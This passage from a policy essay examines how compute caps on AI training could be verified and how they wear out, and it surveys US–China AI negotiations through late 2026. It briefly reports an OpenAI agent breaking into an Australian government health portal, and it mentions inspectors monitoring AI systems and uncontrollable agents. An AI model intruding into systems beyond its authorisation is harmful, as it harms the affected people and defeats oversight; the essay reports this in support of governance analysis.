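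| Power meters inside data centres | Large undeclared workloads | Workloads within the margin of error | After more research; engineers could fit them to existing sites |
| Training records and network taps | Whether a declared run took place as described | Runs at hidden sites | After more research; the strongest taps need new hardware |
| Secure chips | Nearly everything a chip does | Older or hacked chips | After more research and the replacement of many chips |
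| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any kind of breach | Small, loyal teams | Almost at once |

Only the first of the new technologies has a date. Baker and colleagues call for pilot projects for the meters, taps and secure chips, and for experts to try to defeat the devices. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an assessment that the highest levels of assurance, with continuous monitoring against active deception, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Countries that wanted to slow down in early 2027 would have to rely mainly on visits, satellites, spies, whistleblowers and the off switch.

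### How a compute cap wears out

Negotiators would probably set a cap on training compute well below the level they think dangerous. Suppose they set it at one-tenth of what a dangerous system needs. If the compute needed to build such a system falls threefold a year, that margin lasts about 2.1 years. If it falls 13-fold a year, the margin lasts about 11 months.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all training compute, with an 80% chance that the figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The margin lasts one year at tenfold, and between seven months and 3.3 years across the range. Other estimates vary just as widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites two- to sixfold a year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of about sixfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's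 *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests a rate that might be as high as 60-fold, at which the margin would last less than seven months.

The 13-fold figure comes from a separate Epoch AI estimate, published in September 2026, of how fast the price of reaching a given test score falls. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper and companies compete harder, and they reflect the cost of running a model, whereas the cap limits training compute. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices were falling five- to tenfold a year, of which better algorithms explained only about threefold. The price figure and Epoch AI's best guess for training happen to give similar lifetimes for the cap, but the price figure is not evidence for the training estimate.

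The highest estimates may not apply to a capability that nobody has built yet. They measure how cheaply latecomers can match an existing model, and latecomers can save a great deal by training on a stronger model's output. If every developer has stopped short of the forbidden level, there is no stronger model whose output they could use.

A cap on the size of training runs might also slow the efficiency gains that would make it less effective. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examines whether such gains depend on the scale of training. According to Epoch AI, the paper compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer needed about six times less compute in a tiny training run, but 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. If the same holds for frontier models, part of each year's progress in efficiency comes from ever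 larger runs, which the cap would stop. However, the experiments were many thousands of times smaller than frontier runs. Epoch AI also thinks that much of the progress comes from better training data, which developers could keep improving under a cap.

The parties could lower the cap to keep up. At tenfold a year, a cap of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to 10²⁵ after one year and 10²⁴ after two. Over those two years, according to the earlier table, the smallest cluster that could break the cap in about nine months would shrink from 10,000 chips, which satellites can usually find, to 100, which fit in a shipping container. At threefold a year, the same reduction would take about four years. Developers are also learning to spread a training run over several distant clusters, each of which may be too small to need monitoring. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that verification could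 hold back a given capability forever, and would use the time it gains to prepare defences.

Barnett describes how a cap could fail more suddenly. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it afterwards. The files of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can do enough AI research to produce a dangerous successor. Once such a model exists, inspectors would have to watch even small clusters to make sure no one was using it. If the AI Futures Project is right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, states may have only about a year in which limits on training alone would be enough.

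### Research that leaves few traces

A lasting pause would also have to restrain research that makes training more efficient, which inspectors can hardly detect. Scher cites a study which found that researchers used fewer than eight H100 chips to develop about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. No known method could find every cluster of that size in the world.

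But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need to test them on large clusters, which inspectors can watch. Inspectors can also look for the results of secret research. Under *An International Agreement*, medium-sized training runs could use only approved methods, so a new technique in one of them would be evidence of a breach. An unexplained improvement in a company's models would be another warning sign.

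Inspectors could find researchers more easily than experiments. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. An agreement could make some of their work illegal and place auditors at the leading companies, much as the American nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at power plants since 1978. Evaluators like those METR sent to Anthropic could do some of this auditing. To protect trade secrets, an AI system could read a company's code and report only whether it found forbidden research. Inspectors would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the system or hidden code from it.

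Such rules could help even if some researchers broke them. Scher guesses, with little confidence, that legal penalties and lost investment would cut the effort spent on frontier research to 1–10% of its former level. Cotra assumed that progress is proportional to the square root of researchers' labour. On that assumption, cutting labour to a tenth would slow progress to about a third of its former pace, so a margin that would have lasted one year would last just over three. The margin would last longer if researchers also had much less compute for experiments.

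AIs that do research could undo much of this gain. A secret project could run as many copies of them as its chips allowed, leaving few people for inspectors to interview. According to Scher, inspectors would have one advantage because governments can monitor AI systems far more closely than the law or public opinion would let them monitor people. But governments could monitor only the AI systems on computers they had already found.

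## Agreements between the United States and China

Inspectors can check only the limits that governments have agreed on, and a limit on the most capable AI would achieve little unless both the United States and China accepted it. Whether they could agree depends partly on whether they want the same thing from AI.

### Whether there is one race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the influential *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States and China are racing for superintelligence. He thought it could arrive by the end of the decade and that a country a few months behind might never recover. He also thought that China could catch up by stealing American research, and that it could build power stations faster than the United States. He wanted the United States to lead by two years instead of two months, partly so that it could spend some of that time on safety.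 He thought a treaty between close rivals would be very unstable because either could easily break it and race ahead.

Some Chinese companies also say they aim to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called it the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence. The Chinese government's published plans focus more on using AI. Its 2017 strategy and its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set no date for AGI. The 2017 strategy aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and the "AI Plus" plan aims to have AI agents and smart devices in use almost everywhere by the same year.

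The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence that the Chinese state is pushing to build superintelligence. He and Stephen Cave warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing. Such talk makes rivals feel less secure and less willing to cooperate, which can start a real race.

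In the trust dilemma, with the earlier payoffs and *D* = 20, the United States does better to hold back only if it thinks China is more than 50% likely to do the same. Suppose the true figure is 70%, but constant talk of a race leads American officials to estimate 40%. They then race, which gives China a reason to race too, even though it would probably have held back otherwise.

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that President Trump has described beating China as the main thing that matters in AI. By contrast, according to the official Chinese account in Yicai's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), President Xi told Trump in September 2026 that the two countries should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other. But China is behind, so it has an obvious interest in saying this, and a government could keep a military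 AI programme out of its published plans.

China is behind mainly in computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in a large sample of AI clusters and China about 15%. The gap between the best models is smaller. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) put it at about six months in 2025, and Amodei more recently put it at no more than 6 to 12 months. Neither gap is evidence of whether China wants to race, because a shortage of chips would slow it down either way. Liang has said that the American ban on advanced chips holds DeepSeek back more than any lack of money.

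There is stronger evidence that companies are racing to build superintelligence than that states are. That leaves some room for an agreement, since China would give up less by limiting frontier training if its government mainly wants to spread existing AI through the economy. But Beijing could change its priorities quickly if it came to believe that wars would be won by whoever had the best models.

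### A treaty to stop

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would stop the development of more capable general AI. It would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for R1, its model of early 2025, so the ban would cover new models well below the frontier.

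The lower threshold of 10²² operations looks hard to enforce. The draft allows up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites, and these could reach the threshold in about 18 days at 40% of their rated speed. Inspectors would therefore depend on the owners of small clusters to report their runs.

An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement. Either country could ask to inspect a suspicious site in the other's territory, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours. But the council would have to approve every inspection by consensus, so each country could block inspections of its own sites. The draft is less strict here than the Baruch Plan, which would have abolished the veto on punishing violators. A veto makes the treaty easier to sign, and using it would at least arouse suspicion. Both countries would also continue to gather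 their own intelligence.

Members of the treaty would respond to a breach with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the violator's AI projects. Disrupting a great power's projects would come close to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Countries outside the treaty would get no AI chips. MIRI's researchers consider this wide coverage necessary because a pause by the United States alone might gain only six months, and a pause by the United States and China alone perhaps a couple of years before another country or group caught up.

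The draft treaty has no fixed end date. Governments might lift the limits once researchers had built a record over several years of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) and agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence, which could take decades. The MIRI researchers accept that the treaty would give up America's lead and might expose secrets to inspectors, and that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign it. They propose starting with transparency measures and adding the limits in stages.

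### Plan A

The AI Futures Project doubts that a permanent stop would last. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario, called "Plan A", is a recommendation, not a prediction.

*A short summary of AI 2040*, written by a reader, describes an agreement in which both countries declare their computers and the whole world stops training new models for a time. After long negotiations, training resumes under joint rules. Frontier companies must publish their algorithms, but they keep the trained models secret so that terrorists and covert projects can't run them. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an account of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, data centres that only serve customers could keep their work private. The agreement would also forbid using AI systems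 to speed up AI research so much that superintelligence arrived within a few years.

Scott Alexander writes in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten) that an agreement would require chip factories, buyers and data centres to register and accept inspections. Eventually the chips would carry software that let the US or Chinese government stop them at any time.

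Supporters of Plan A and supporters of a full stop disagree mainly about how long an agreement would last and whether stronger models help safety research. The AI Futures Project points out that the START nuclear treaties collapsed after thirty years. If an AI treaty also collapsed, a race might resume in worse conditions, so the project would rather continue developing AI carefully while the agreement holds. It concedes that a full stop is better if the agreement is stable and stronger models bring more danger than insight.

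Plan A prepares for the deal's collapse by having China build its new data centres in Canada and the United States build its own in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, the rival could quickly seize them, so each owner would destroy its machines first. But if the machines survived, the world would have more computing power for a race than if it had stopped. Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's authors, accepts that building the data centres makes sense only if fast scaling brings large benefits and both the inspections and the destruction are reliable. If each of these three conditions had an independent 80% chance of holding, all three would hold only about half the time.

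*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains how to make computing visible but not how the two governments would decide what to allow. The off switch partly answers this, because either government can stop everything if they cannot agree. But that gives great leverage to whichever side has less to gain from further progress. Friedman's deeper objection, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is that monitoring can reveal a breach but gives neither state a reason to stay in the agreement once the balance of power has changed. The hostage data centres address this commitment problem only as long as each side can reach the other's.

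The verification technology may also arrive too late. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a brief summary, reports that it would take one to two years to develop. If work began in January 2027, the technology would be ready between January 2028 and January 2029. By then, according to the AI Futures Project's November forecast, AI may already outperform top experts at virtually all tasks. The opening halt in training, which governments could verify with cruder methods, has therefore become the most urgent part of the plan. Kokotajlo suggested in a July interview, described by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. This would at least let work begin before a treaty exists.

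### A joint project, or narrow exchanges

States could also build the most dangerous systems together. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several such proposals. One would allow only a "Joint AI Safety Laboratory" to train models using more than 10²³ operations. Another would reserve training above 10²⁴ operations for a "Multinational AGI Consortium", and a third would set the limit by level of risk instead of computing power. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft treaty for such a regime, modelled partly on the treaties that restrict nuclear and chemical weapons.

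If the members shared the results, a joint project would remove much of the reason to race, since it would matter less who finished first. This would lower what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. But the members would have to share their best methods from the beginning, and the country hosting the machines could seize them. Such projects are also slow. The United States and China both belong to ITER, an international fusion project that began with a 2006 agreement, and its reactor is still under construction.

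Many Chinese scholars prefer smaller agreements. *China US launch AI dialogue*, from a newsletter on AI safety in China, quotes a Tsinghua University scholar who calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. She would start with risks that both countries clearly share, such as criminals using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. She also worries that one side might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. Her suggestions include comparing safety tests, rehearsing emergencies, agreeing on terms and warning each other of incidents.

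| Design | What it limits | Who enforces it | How it ends | Time it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | A council led by the United States and China, with sanctions and possibly disruption | When governments judge superintelligence safe, perhaps after decades | Inspectors could start with existing methods |
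| Plan A | The speed of progress and the secrecy of research | Both governments, each able to stop the chips | Superintelligence around 2040, or destruction of the data centres if the deal fails | One to two years for verification technology |
| Joint project | Training above a set level by anyone else | The member states | Depends on the proposal | Probably years |
| Narrow exchanges | Nothing | Nobody | Either side can stop talking | Weeks or months |

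### Trading chips for safety

Since China lacks advanced chips, the United States could offer to sell them in return for safety commitments. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposed a club whose members would regulate frontier AI, share its benefits and keep chips from countries that refused to join. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the club would offer technology in return for restraint. Exports might also help inspectors, who can trace a chip from a known American supplier more easily than one from a Chinese factory.

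Opponents reply that the chips would shorten the lead that lets American companies be careful. If, as in the figures above, the United States has five times China's computing power and the compute behind frontier models grows about 4.5-fold a year, the American lead is roughly 13 months. Exports that doubled China's computing power would reduce this to a little over seven months. The United States would lose about five and a half months, so it would want a commitment that gained more time than that. This rough estimate ignores talent and methods, which also affect the lead.

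Another problem is that China could break its promises after the chips arrived. The United States could deliver the chips in four batches, each worth about six weeks of its lead, and stop if China broke a promise. That would deter cheating until the last batch, after which China would have no more deliveries to lose. A steady supply of newer chips would work better than a single sale, as long as China still wanted them.

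By late 2026 it was unclear how much China wanted American chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on a "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, the best chip that China may buy with a licence. He attributed this to the Chinese building their own chips, though he said they were probably many years behind. Beijing also worries that American chips are a security risk. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chip might contain tracking or shut-off functions, which inspectors of an AI treaty would want.

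So far the two governments have used chip controls to settle other disputes. According to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the United States eased controls on chips such as the H200 and China suspended its controls on rare earths as part of a wider effort to calm relations. Neither government got a safety commitment in return. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again, including for foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

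### What the governments have done

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese protested against American restrictions. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) judges that the meeting brought no meaningful progress. In Lima that November, the two presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached before the new talks. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of government in Washington.

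Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that China's foreign ministry described the result more broadly, as a dialogue between governments, and announced it before the White House formally did. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) thought the summit had made the two countries' dealings on AI more pragmatic and that the long-term prospects for cooperation were promising.

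Expectations for the first meeting were low. Quartz (2026) reported in July that China wanted technical rather than political talks. Paul Triolo, a consultant, expected the officials to start by defining basic terms such as "frontier model" (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). The Chinese commerce ministry said the officials met in September as part of the two countries' trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

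Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the presidents agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two official versions are almost identical, but the White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese text, quoted beside the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still refers to AI. The difference is trivial in itself, but a treaty that limited "superintelligence" would require both countries to agree on what the word means.

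Each government also set limits on the dialogue. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China called it an important pathway but wanted the United Nations to remain the main forum (Xinhua, 2026, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*). The United States therefore wants to handle the matter with China alone or at home, while China wants other countries to help write the rules.

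Many people have compared the incident channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. China Central Television did so in October 2026, in a programme that called the channel an important breakthrough. Kevin Rudd, head of the Asia Society, told the broadcaster that he understood the channel was already running. But in mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert.

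Governments can also use a hotline to share only what they know. The same Chinese programme described how an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal in June 2026. OpenAI noticed in August and told Australia on 10 September. If an American company's agent attacked a Chinese system and the company took as long to notice, Beijing would probably discover the attack first, and an American denial would sound like a lie. For the hotline to work, companies would have to detect incidents quickly and be required to report them.

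### The Shenzhen meeting

Bessent set out the American plan for the next round on 10 November. The two sides would compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Later talks might cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons, as The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) had reported in September. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan contained no commitment to slow down.

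Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in major military operations. The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026) that Trump told reporters he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together.

If Beijing confirms it, the military principle would go further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But one of Bessent's two sentences covers every military decision, while the other covers only major operations. Neither side could easily check whether a human had made a decision or only approved a machine's proposal. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

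Both accounts of what the presidents agreed come from the American side. Neither Reuters nor Sputnik cites a joint text or a Chinese official, and neither reports whether the officials' dialogue due in November was held separately. On the evidence so far, the November round produced a principle for military AI and a promise of common rules, but no limit on training, chips or model releases.

### The Manchester Compact

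Other governments would have to accept whatever the United States and China decide. On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

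The G20 includes both the United States and China, and it decides by consensus. Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so a binding compact has little chance under the present American government. A statement of principles has a better chance, because the White House Accord already asks American companies to accept outside auditors, and Xi has publicly supported human control of AI. Nothing in the outline would limit how fast anyone develops AI. A compact agreed late in 2027 might also come after the superhuman AI researcher that the AI Futures Project expects that year.

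### Did shorter timelines help?

Talks between the United States and China have become easier as AI has grown more capable. One meeting in 2024 led nowhere, but in 2026 the presidents discussed AI at three summits in seven months. Carnegie's account suggests this was because both governments could see the danger of AI-enabled cyberattacks, and neither had to believe in superintelligence to want protection from them. By May, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Chinese models would probably soon match them. Bessent had also warned that criminals could use AI to attack American banks.

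The governments agreed to talk in May and set up the channel in September, before METR's October findings, so the sudden shift in forecasts cannot explain these first steps. The improvement in trade relations probably mattered as well. Bessent handles both trade and AI for the United States, and the first AI meeting was part of a trade negotiation. If the trade truce fails, the AI talks may lapse as the Geneva channel did.

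The two countries are no closer to binding limits. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. After Shenzhen, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. China has asked for technical exchanges and a larger role for the UN, but neither would limit its own companies. This fits the earlier models of racing. The countries can warn each other about hackers without giving up their positions in the race, but a cap on training would require them to give up positions that become more valuable as transformative AI gets closer.

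Short timelines also leave less time to negotiate. The first START treaty took nine years of intermittent talks, but five powers agreed on the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 in under three months. If transformative AI is a year or two away, only a quick negotiation like the naval one would finish in time. It would need leaders who had already decided to stop and a limit simple enough to check with existing methods.

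Still, the forecasts changed only weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, and governments rarely change policy that quickly. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. It would be a modest result if they agreed on a definition of an incident or on a test of whether AI can do AI research unaided, but a trigger for a joint pause would need both.
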